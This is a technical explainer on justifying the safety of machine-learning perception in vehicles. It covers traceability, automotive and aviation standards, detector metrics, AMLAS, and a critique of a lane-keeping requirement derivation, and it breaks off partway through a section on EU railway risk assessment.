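# Justifying the safety of machine-learning perception when requirements cannot be traced

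## How safety-critical software is usually shown to be safe

Cars, aircraft, trains and factory vehicles increasingly depend on software that interprets signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). This software, called the perception component, turns the signals into statements about the world, such as "person, 20 metres ahead". Engineers now mostly build perception components by machine learning. They train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on many example images instead of writing rules for recognising a person.

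Safety engineering developed around software whose required behavior can be written down. Someone writes the requirements, someone writes the program, and testers check the program against the requirements. A pedestrian detector does not fit this procedure because nobody knows how to write down what a person looks like in an image. Its developers have to justify its safety on other grounds, mostly error rates on test data.

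### Hazards, risk and requirements

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, takes its basic definitions from an international guide for standards writers. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. No system has zero risk, so *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, treats a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level differs, for example, between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. The risk that remains after all safety measures are in place is the residual risk, and the rule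 for deciding whether to accept it is the risk acceptance criterion.

Civil aviation regulators require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a rate of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and each condition occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have, on average, about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime.

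A requirement is a statement of what a system, or part of it, must do or must never do. Verification means checking that the system meets its requirements. Validation means checking that it is fit for its purpose in real use, including whether the requirements were the right ones. The results of both checks hold only within the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. The National Academies give the example of an automated-driving system meant only for freeways, by day and in good weather. The evidence gathered for that system does not apply in fog.

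### The V-model, with a parking brake

Developers commonly arrange the work in a V. They refine requirements down the left side, from the whole system to single pieces of software, and write the code at the bottom. They then test up the right side, from single pieces to the complete system, and each level of testing checks whether the requirements opposite it are met. They write so much before coding partly because an error in the requirements is far cheaper to fix before anyone has built on it.

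In an invented but ordinary example, the driver of an electric delivery van releases the parking brake with a button. The engineers add an interlock, which is logic that blocks an action until certain conditions hold.

| Level | What the engineers write | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Hazard H-1: the parked van rolls away and hits someone, because the brake came off with no driver ready to hold it | Drivers use the van on real delivery rounds while engineers look for roll-aways (validation) |
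| System | SYS-4: the parking brake stays on unless a foot is on the brake pedal and the driver's door is shut | On a steep ramp, a tester tries to release the brake with the door open, then with no foot on the pedal |
| Software | SW-12: send the release command only if someone presses the button, brake pressure reads at least 10 bar and the door switch reads "shut"; count a missing reading as a "no" | On a bench, a tester feeds simulated readings to the controller and unplugs each sensor in turn |
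| Code | One function with one three-part condition, tagged SW-12 | Four small tests, T-31 to T-34 |

The hazard also determines how strict everything below it has to be. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, developers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved can still prevent the harm). Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or no level, in which case ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the grid. For example, a parked van that rolls into a busy street can kill, drivers frequently park on slopes, and nobody is in the driver's seat to stop it. If engineers assign this event the top class for all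 three factors, it receives level D. Lowering any one of the ratings by one class gives level C.

The requirement is exact by the time it reaches SW-12. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA overview by Goodloe, gives the general form. Let ψ be the conditions at the start, φ the requirement and S the system. S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S ends in a state where φ is true. For the interlock, ψ covers any combination of sensor readings, including missing ones, and φ is the rule about when the release command may go out. Goodloe calls a requirement in this form an "actionable specification". Anyone who knows φ also knows what a wrong result looks like, so a tester can decide in advance which outcome counts as a failure.

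Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can block the release by itself. In T-31, all three conditions are "yes" and the brake should release. T-32, T-33 and T-34 each change a different condition to "no", and the brake should stay on. Aviation standards require this kind of coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical software.

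### What traceability is for

Requirements traceability means documented links from each hazard to a requirement, to the design and code that implement that requirement, and to the test that checks it. For the van, the chain runs from H-1 through SYS-4 and SW-12 to one function and its four tests. Keeping thousands of such links up to date is tedious but useful.

An assessor can find gaps by following the links downwards. If H-1 led to no requirement, SW-12 to no code, or the code to no test, the assessor could find the missing link without knowing anything about brakes.

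Tracing code back up to the requirements exposes code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer added a workshop mode that releases the brake regardless of the door switch, and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions this mode, so no test derived from the requirements will run it. Rushby points out that finding such code is one of the unstated purposes of the coverage rule in aviation. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can see which code the tests never reach and must either justify or delete it.

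The links also show how a passed test bears on safety. T-33 alone shows only that a function returned "no" for one set of inputs, but because it traces through SW-12 to SYS-4, it is also evidence that the van will not roll away when the driver steps out and leaves the door open.

Daw and Holloway observe in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that nearly all assurance standards, in aviation and elsewhere, aim for a product that has a proper specification (Intent), does everything in it (Correctness), and does nothing it should not (Innocuity). Traceability helps greatly with Correctness and Innocuity but less with Intent, because a link from a hazard to a requirement shows only that somebody thought the requirement was sufficient, and they may have been wrong.

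That judgement needs an argument, which is usually set out in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. In the van's safety case, the main claim would be that roll-aways are acceptably rare, the argument would be based on the requirements, and the test results would be the evidence. Other industries, including civil aviation, rely more on standards that specify the evidence in advance and leave the argument unwritten. Rushby sees advantages in both. A standard draws on decades of experience but may suit a novel system badly, and nobody will notice the mismatch if the reasoning behind the standard was never written down. A safety case can be tailored to one system,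 but it may be poor. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

### The hidden premise

This approach assumes that the requirements are complete, so a system that meets them is safe. The documents seldom state this assumption. In aviation, engineers rely on it at the point where safety analysis stops. Safety analysis, as Rushby describes it, works down from the aircraft through its systems to components that nobody analyses further for safety. Engineers write requirements for those components and then demand only that the implementation be correct. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby writes that DO-178B, the aviation software guideline of the time, "is about correctness, not safety".

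The van example shows how the premise can fail. A driver parks on a hill and leaves a child in the cab with the door shut. The child stands on the pedal, presses the button and climbs down again. The van rolls away, even though every sensor reading is accurate, the code does what SW-12 prescribes and all the tests have passed. The mistake lies between H-1 and SYS-4, where the engineers took a foot on the pedal as proof of a driver. The IET gives a similar example, the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which becomes ambiguous when the signal breaks down or a police officer waves the traffic through.

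Rushby distinguishes correct software, which meets the requirements as written, from "perfect" software, which meets the requirements as they should have been and so will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The distinction helps with an old puzzle about DO-178B, which lists 28 objectives for software whose failure has minor consequences and 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The extra objectives all add evidence of correctness, but regulators want a lower failure rate in the catastrophic case. Building on work by Littlewood and others, Rushby argues that more evidence of correctness raises the probability that the software is perfect, and that one can estimate a failure rate from that probability.

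Conventional engineering has a very good safety record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, which means a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. It is harder to say how much of this is due to requirements and tests, because Rushby also credits thorough accident investigation, slow change from one aircraft generation to the next, and a small number of companies with long experience. A mistaken requirement in the van is at least easy to repair once found. The engineers add a check for the driver's key, and add one more requirement and a few more tests to the chain.

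### The standards in brief

Five documents recur in debates about learned perception.

- ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles.
- ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a function's specification or its performance falls short.
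- ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the risk that AI elements, chiefly trained models, add to a road vehicle.
- UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision.
- DO-178C, which RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates to 2011, covers the assurance of software on aircraft.

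The case of the child in the cab illustrates the difference between the first two, because nothing malfunctioned. None of the five is definitive. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and in March 2026 the next edition of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was at the working-draft stage. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way of complying with its rules, but not the only way (FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

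### How a detector is trained and scored

To train a pedestrian detector, annotators first draw a box around each object in thousands of images and label it, for example as "pedestrian". A training algorithm then runs the network on these images and computes a loss, a number that grows with every missed object, wrong label and misplaced box. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. No one gives the network a definition of a pedestrian. The developers hold back some of the labelled images for testing, because a network can do well on its training images and still fail on new ones.

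To score the detector, testers compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes and count a match when the two overlap enough, commonly by half of their combined area. A labelled pedestrian without a match is a false negative, or miss. A detection with no pedestrian behind it is a false positive, or false alarm. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were real:

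recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector finds 950 of them and raises 100 false alarms. Its recall is 95% and its precision about 90%. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and developers can trade recall against precision by changing the threshold below which the system ignores a detection. With a higher threshold, the detector might find 900 pedestrians and raise only 20 false alarms, for a recall of 90% and a precision of about 98%. A missed pedestrian can mean the car doesn't brake, and a false alarm can make it brake hard in front of a lorry, so neither threshold is clearly safer.

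The National Academies contrast the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems may have to achieve. The gap is real, but the figures have different units. The ImageNet figure counts errors per image, many of which do no harm, while the 10⁻⁹ figure, in aviation, counts dangerous failures per hour. A recall of 95% gives equal weight to missing a person behind a fence 80 metres away and missing a person stepping off the kerb. A miss also cannot be traced to a requirement in the way that a failed T-33 could be traced to SW-12.

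## Why requirements cannot be traced through learned perception

When a parking-brake test fails, an engineer can trace the failure to a line of code, a requirement and a hazard. The same search breaks down at several points when a detector misses a pedestrian, and fixing one does not fix the others. There is no complete definition of a pedestrian to start from, and the training images used in its place omit some cases. No part of the network implements any particular requirement, and vehicles keep encountering things on the road that nobody listed.

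Borg (2019) reports on a series of workshops in which Swedish automotive experts confirmed that the existing standard ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks.

### A pedestrian has no complete definition

Engineers can still specify much of what a perception component must do. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from the requirement that a self-driving car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assume a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking, and conclude that the detector must find anyone on the crossing, or within a metre of it, when the car is still 50 metres away. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also place the person within 50 centimetres of their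 true position.

These numbers concern distance, time and position, and would apply equally to a hand-written program. None of them describes a person. The requirements use the word "pedestrian" at every level, from the car down to the detector, but never define it.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses almost the same example. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" would have to state which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many errors in a row it can tolerate before the car does something unsafe. Gauerhof and colleagues deal with distance and errors, but the characteristics are harder to specify. An engineer could rule that a wheelchair user and a child in a cardboard robot costume count as pedestrians, and that a life-size figure on a bus shelter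 does not. But the ruling is in words, while the detector receives about 6.2 million numbers for each high-definition frame (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colours), and nobody knows how to express the ruling in terms of those numbers. The National Academies ask "how would one specify that there is a car in an image" but do not answer the question.

A tester could use the requirement φ to recognise a wrong result from the parking brake, but has only the annotators' labels to judge the detector's results.

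Perception can be partly specified. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023), which calls perception components "generally underspecified", gives a method for deciding which objects a detector has to find, based on whether the vehicle must respond to them under minimum rules of behavior. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops a formal language for requirements on perception over space and time. An engineer could use such a language to require that the box around a pedestrian never vanish from one frame to the next while the person is still in view. Such rules can expose important errors and contradictory outputs, but they do not determine whether a given patch of pixels is a person.

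### Training data in place of a specification

Developers give a learned component examples instead of a definition, and the National Academies treat this training set as the component's specification. Nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar scan, so "this specification will always be incomplete".

Covering the gaps between training examples requires an assumption of smoothness: if an input lies between two examples, the right answer should lie between their labels. This is reasonable for a pedestrian at 30 metres when the training set has the same person at 25 and 35 metres, but it is much less clear what lies "between" a pedestrian and a cyclist. Neural networks also do not reliably behave smoothly. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the strong nonlinearity which lets networks learn such complicated tasks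 also means a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal.

According to Finding 3-4 of the National Academies, engineers need to specify a learned component by the amount of training data and the dimensions along which the data must vary, and they need new tools to do it. These requirements can be traced in the ordinary way, since an assessor can check, for example, whether a data set contains pictures taken in rain.

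Gauerhof and colleagues wrote a set of requirements for detecting pedestrians at a crossing. Some are exact. For example, the box an annotator draws around a pedestrian must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. The five completeness requirements are less precise. They call for a "sufficient" range of environmental factors, pedestrians, distances, degrees of occlusion and effects of system failures. Without a definition of a pedestrian, nobody can derive how much variety is sufficient.

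In practice, developers estimate by experiment how much training data they need. As the National Academies describe it, they train on growing amounts of data, plot how accuracy improves, choose a target accuracy and read off how much data is needed to reach it. The target is a compromise between the cost of data, the remaining error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. This is sensible engineering, but it differs from SW-12, where the hazard determined what the code had to do.

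### No line of code to trace to

SW-12 could be traced to one function with one three-part condition, but a requirement about pedestrians at 50 metres can be traced only to the network as a whole, because training adjusts its parameters together and no group of them belongs to that requirement. Researchers can sometimes work out what a single neuron responds to, but a neuron that responds to legs does not implement any requirement, so a reviewer cannot approve it against one. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2023) says that learned functions lack the link from requirements to lines of code, and proposes to compensate with explicit links between development artefacts.

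Those links help an assessor see which data and tests belong to which requirement, but they do not replace the upward trace, which would have exposed the forgotten workshop mode in the van. The equivalent in a network is a spurious correlation. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs. No requirement called for this reliance on snow, and measuring code coverage would not have revealed it, because the program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications whatever the image shows. Testers have to look for such shortcuts directly, for example by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes.

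Repairs are also harder to contain. In the van, the engineers could add a check for the driver's key and a few tests. If a detector misses wheelchair users, its developers can add pictures of them and retrain, but retraining can change the output for every other image, so the earlier test results may no longer hold.

### One network from camera to steering

Some developers train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, instead of using a separate perception component whose output people can inspect. The car must still stop for a pedestrian at the crossing, but the limits of one missed frame in five and 50 centimetres no longer apply, because the network need not report a pedestrian at all. Testers have no misses to count, and if the car drives on, they cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the person or estimated the person's speed wrongly.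 Engineers also lose an obvious place for a guard, a simpler component that could compare the detected objects with radar before the car acts on them.

Developers can train such a network to report objects alongside its driving commands. The reports are useful for diagnosis, but a correct report does not prove that the braking depends on it.

The design has one advantage for the safety argument, which is that it is easier to specify what a car should do than what a person looks like. A tester can recognize that the car has hit a pedestrian without having to define "pedestrian". However, evidence at the level of the vehicle takes far more driving to collect, because collisions and near misses are rare, whereas a tester can check every frame for perception errors.

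### The open world

Even a complete definition and a perfect data set would describe only what somebody had thought of. The National Academies use the term "open world" for a setting where systems will meet new objects and situations even within their operational design domain. A car in such a setting needs a way to detect that an object is new, and its makers need a routine for collecting examples, retraining the network and adjusting how the car responds.

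Detecting novelty is itself a learned task and subject to error. A novelty detector compares an object's internal representation with those of familiar objects, but a network learns to represent only what its training task required. If a new kind of vehicle differs from known ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the detector will classify it as familiar. Specifying data for a novelty detector is nearly paradoxical, because developers usually want to train on any novel example they collect, which makes it no longer novel.

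The boundary of the operational design domain has the same weakness. A rule may forbid driving in fog, but the car first has to recognise fog, perhaps with another learned component.

According to Finding 3-7, which concerns these assumptions, the validity of learned components depends on whether the training data covered every important direction of variation, particularly when the components detect novelty and departures from the operating domain. Nobody can check this before deployment. Conventional systems can also encounter unlisted cases, such as the child in the van's cab, but the interlock had only three inputs, while the conditions on a street cannot be reduced to a short list.

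In Finding 3-1, the National Academies say that learned components have "significant error rates", both because sensors capture only part of the scene and because the components are statistical by nature. They go further in Finding 3-8, judging today's learned components not good enough for safety-critical use because the components' statistical assumptions give rare events too little weight and nobody can guarantee equal performance in all operating conditions. They want developers to redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. Their judgment is about components, so a vehicle may still be safe if its other parts catch enough of the errors, and the National Academies ask designers to assume that perception will never be perfect.

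### How a gap becomes a failure

Burton's causal model connects these gaps to harm. Suppose the training set contains few wheelchair users. The trained network then has an insufficiency, a weakness that stays hidden until some input exposes it. Then a wheelchair user crosses in low light, which is the triggering condition, and the network fails to detect them. Later processing, such as a plausibility check, might still catch the error. If it does not, the car drives on, and Burton counts this as a safety-related failure. Burton builds on ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262 because nothing has malfunctioned.

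Burton also writes down what a safety requirement on such a component could look like:

for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

Here M(i) is the component's output for input i. A stands for the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, and G for the guarantees, such as a limit on misses in a row. The form matches the ψ and φ of the parking brake. But G is only a set of constraints on the output, because nobody can list the right output for every image, and for the same reason nobody can prove the statement for all inputs. Burton therefore replaces it with a probability:

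P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

This probability weights each input by how often it occurs in real use. Burton concedes that for automated driving nobody can know those frequencies perfectly. A failure rate measured on test images weights every image equally, so it approximates the true rate only as well as the test set reflects real driving. Burton also considers it essential to argue that the requirements themselves have no significant gaps, but leaves that argument to other work.

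The guarantees must cover runs of errors as well as single ones. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision involving Apollo, the open-source driving software led by Baidu. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took the person into account. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as though nobody were there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid the collision.

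A requirement that a detector miss a person in at most one frame in five might not rule out a long run of consecutive misses, because Gauerhof and colleagues do not specify the length of the sequence over which to count. Over 50 frames, a detector could miss the person ten times in a row and still comply.

### An audit of Apollo

Apollo's code is public, so outsiders can try to build a chain of requirements for it. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assesses version 7.0 for a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. The assessors described the operational design domain, analysed the hazards and set safety goals with risk levels. They turned the goals for the whole system into goals for its components using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. They then wrote separate lists of safety requirements for conventional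 software and for machine learning, and searched Apollo's design for decisions that would satisfy each requirement.

The design met 38 of the 58 requirements identified, including all those on conventional software. The 20 it failed were all on machine learning, and they made up most of the machine-learning requirements.

The audit shows that people can write requirements specific to machine learning and trace them up to hazards. In Apollo, tracing mostly failed further down, where the design included no measure to meet a requirement. The audit covers only one version of Apollo on one short road, and it counts a requirement as met at design level if the design includes a suitable measure. The 38 requirements met are therefore little evidence of how well Apollo drives.

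Tracing also fails when a component has no safety requirements. Nobody writes them if the hazard analysis rates the component as needing only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues use case studies to show that deficient perception can create hazards even in these components.

### The best case for traceability

Many safety engineers think the chain of traceability can be repaired. Their most developed method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York created. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: assurance scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety case, which engineers fill in with claims, assumptions, justifications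 and evidence. They return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

The worked example is a car that has to obey stop signs. In outline, the engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They combine this with the number of signs on the route to get the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so they can then work out how many frames need a detection, and the braking distance determines how early. The paper does not print the arithmetic, but arrives at these requirements for the detector:

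- It shall detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It shall report a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It shall place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

For the network's developers, all this becomes one number, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines recall, precision and the placement of bounding boxes. The network must also meet this threshold across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Even this short list allows 1,728 combinations of values.

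AMLAS requires engineers to state reasoning they would otherwise leave implicit. For the stop sign, they must show that a mean average precision of 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements, and either have experts review the translation or simulate a system that meets the translated requirement. Justifying the 0.90 will be hard because mean average precision pools all the signs in the test set, so a detector could score 0.90 and still miss one uncommon design of stop sign every time.

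Others have shown that engineers can complete such a chain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for the learned component of an emergency-braking demonstrator, although it runs in a simulator and has a deliberately minimal operational design domain. The British Standards Institution's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) similarly follows a learned object detector through the standard's phases, but does not address every requirement in the standard.

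### From a lane departure to a recall of 0.910

The most detailed numerical chain comes from another York project. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers. The car travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). It is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, so when centred it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side.

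| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in lateral position may stay above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row (failure probability: 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour) |
| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from old detections for no more than 0.94 s |
| Lane detector | Among other limits, fewer than 94 consecutive frames pass without a detected marking |
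| Trained model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds imply that the camera takes 100 frames per second, so a run of 143 frames lasts 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres. Accuracy here means the share of all frames that the detector gets right, including those where it correctly reports no marking.

This chain improves on the stop-sign example because it explicitly limits runs of errors. A single bad frame does not move a car out of its lane, but a second and a half of bad frames might. Each requirement also has a reason, and a table links the reasons from the vehicle down to the model, so an assessor who looked only for missing links would find none.

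### Recomputing the last step

The links from the frame limit to the model's error rate depend on how errors follow one another. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. They assume that the error probability grows by 5% with each frame, because successive images resemble each other, and conclude that the initial error rate p must be below 0.027. They do not print the formula, but multiplying the probabilities of all 143 frames reproduces their result:

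p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6×10⁻¹⁰, which gives p < 0.027

The factors start at 0.027, pass 1 at the 76th frame, and end at about 27, so the later ones cannot be probabilities. Capping them at 1 raises the limit to about 0.24. Other assumptions about successive frames change it much more.

| Assumption about successive frames | Highest tolerable error rate per frame | Lowest tolerable accuracy |
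|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Error probability grows by 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Error probability grows by 5% per frame without limit | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| An error persists once it has begun | 6×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

If errors were independent, a detector could meet the target while being wrong in 86% of frames, which nobody would accept, but if errors persisted from frame to frame, no practical test could show that a detector was good enough. For the same hazard, 143 frames and target, changing only the assumption about correlation changes the allowed error rate by a factor of more than a billion. The paper offers no measurements to support the 5%. Persistent errors are plausible because the frames are a hundredth of a second apart, and whatever confused the network in one frame, such as a worn marking or low sun on a wet road, will usually still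 be there in the next.

If 6×10⁻¹⁰ is the detector's share of an hourly budget, it should cover every run of 143 frames in the hour, or about 2,500 runs end to end. Correcting for this lowers the limit for independent errors only from 0.86 to 0.82, but it lowers the limit for persistent errors by a factor of at least 2,500.

The model used by Shahbeigi and colleagues produces a requirement of 0.973, but they relax it to 0.889 as a practical lower bound after weighing it against safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of offline validation. That allows about four times as many errors. In the growth formula, the corresponding error rate of 0.111 yields a "probability" with 79 digits before the decimal point. The relaxation may well be justified, since a tracker can bridge short gaps, but the case for it would then depend on evidence about the tracker. The paper gives no calculation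 that leads from the safeguards to 0.889.

The recall and precision requirements have a similar problem. They combine the 0.027 figure with a limit of 0.798 on the share of frames without a detection. The 0.798 limit is consistent with independent frames, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6×10⁻¹⁰, so the requirements rely on two incompatible assumptions about correlation. The resulting thresholds also fail to enforce the 0.027 figure. If nearly every frame contains a marking, a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of about 0.906. It would meet all three thresholds while being wrong in 9.4% of frames. The accuracy requirement adds nothing, because any model that meets the other two will exceed 0.889.

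The model must also keep its mean squared error in locating markings below "0.66 m". Squared error is measured in square metres, and a detector that was always off by 0.81 metres would meet a limit of 0.66 square metres, even though the perception requirement allows an error of only 0.66 metres.

The paper is short and leaves its full derivations to later work, which may correct some of these problems. The dependence on correlation is harder to remove, because any derivation of a per-frame error rate from an hourly target has to assume something about how errors cluster.

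Some perception errors are systematic, meaning that a particular input, a blind spot or a gap in the data triggers them every time, and they can persist until somebody fixes the cause. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that such failures "cannot be addressed through probabilistic guarantees alone". In their approach, developers must eliminate these failures before release, and any reproducible failure that appears in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and sends the team back through the safety process. That rule is sound for the failures that validation finds, but in an open world validation will not find them all. The bottom row of the table applies to the rest.

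### How much of this is due to AI

Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues write in their report on a specialist seminar, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, that machine learning is widely accepted as disrupting safety engineering. Nolte and colleagues, from a German university and companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, think engineers attribute too much of the difficulty to AI. They argue that much of it comes from the open world and would remain if every line of the software were hand-written. Safety is a property of the vehicle's behavior, so engineers can analyze hazards and set safety goals before deciding how to build the perception component.

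In one example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car behaves hazardously if it keeps following the lane too fast to brake in time. The analysis traces this to a gap in the specification, which did not state that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. A hand-written program would have had the same gap. Once engineers find the gap, they can require the car to allow for road users it cannot yet detect, whatever technology it uses.

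The argument is convincing for the upper part of the chain, and the case of the child in the van's cab supports it, since no learned component was involved. It also suits a network that maps sensors directly to driving, where engineers can set requirements on almost nothing but behavior. It helps less at the level where the York chain had problems. Nolte and colleagues accept that data sets, opaque parameters and sensitivity to small input changes are problems specific to AI, and they call for more research on how to break safety measures for the whole vehicle down into performance measures for its learned parts. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires this connection but provides no specific method for making it. In their own example, the step from the car to the network produces the requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas, but nothing in the chain determines how many,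 just as nothing determined what range of pedestrians at the crossing was "sufficient".

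## Arguing directly that the remaining risk is acceptable

A safety case for a parking brake can claim that the software meets every requirement. The same claim about a pedestrian detector is false if the requirement is to find every pedestrian. If the requirement is an error rate that nobody has justified, the claim may be true but is little evidence of safety. Developers can instead argue directly that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is what meeting the requirements was meant to show.

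The new claim changes what a failed test means. If T-33 fails, the van's software does not meet SW-12 and the engineers have to fix it. But if a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 test images, that miss alone does not refute the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developers include it in an estimate of the error rate, convert that rate into an estimate of harm, and compare the harm with a limit. They have to defend both the conversion and the limit.

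In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) says developers have to argue both that their test images represent real use and that properties such as precision, recall and robustness represent the guarantees the component has to keep. Burton expects some gap between estimated and actual risk in any non-trivial system, and wants developers to compensate for it with conservative methods or safeguards elsewhere in the system. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) treat doubts similarly in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, using a method in which the people writing a safety case record each counterargument they can find, and either answer it or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

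In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) find that engineers usually use "safety" to mean that risk is low enough, while dictionaries and some legal texts use it to mean that there is no risk. So outside engineering, "acceptable risk" can sound like an admission of failure. They warn that rules based on the absolute meaning could leave developers in legal uncertainty or keep automated vehicles off the road. A vehicle in an open world can lower its risk by being more cautious, but at some point it becomes too cautious to be useful as transport.

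### Three routes in European railway law

Railways already have a legal procedure for arguments of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" and prescribes a common method for assessing any significant change to a railway. Whether a change is significant depends, among other things, on its novelty and complexity, the worst credible consequence of a failure, and how easily the railway could monitor or reverse the change. Adding a learned obstacle detector to a driverless train would almost certainly count as significant.

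The organisation that wants to make the change, called the proposer, lists the reasonably foreseeable hazards. It can then show that the risk from each is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly.

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people apply it correctly. It must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway sector, or the proposer must justify it to an independent assessor. If the code covers the hazard, the law treats the risk as acceptable and requires no further analysis. This is much like conventional software assurance, in which developers follow a standard and rely on the experience behind it.

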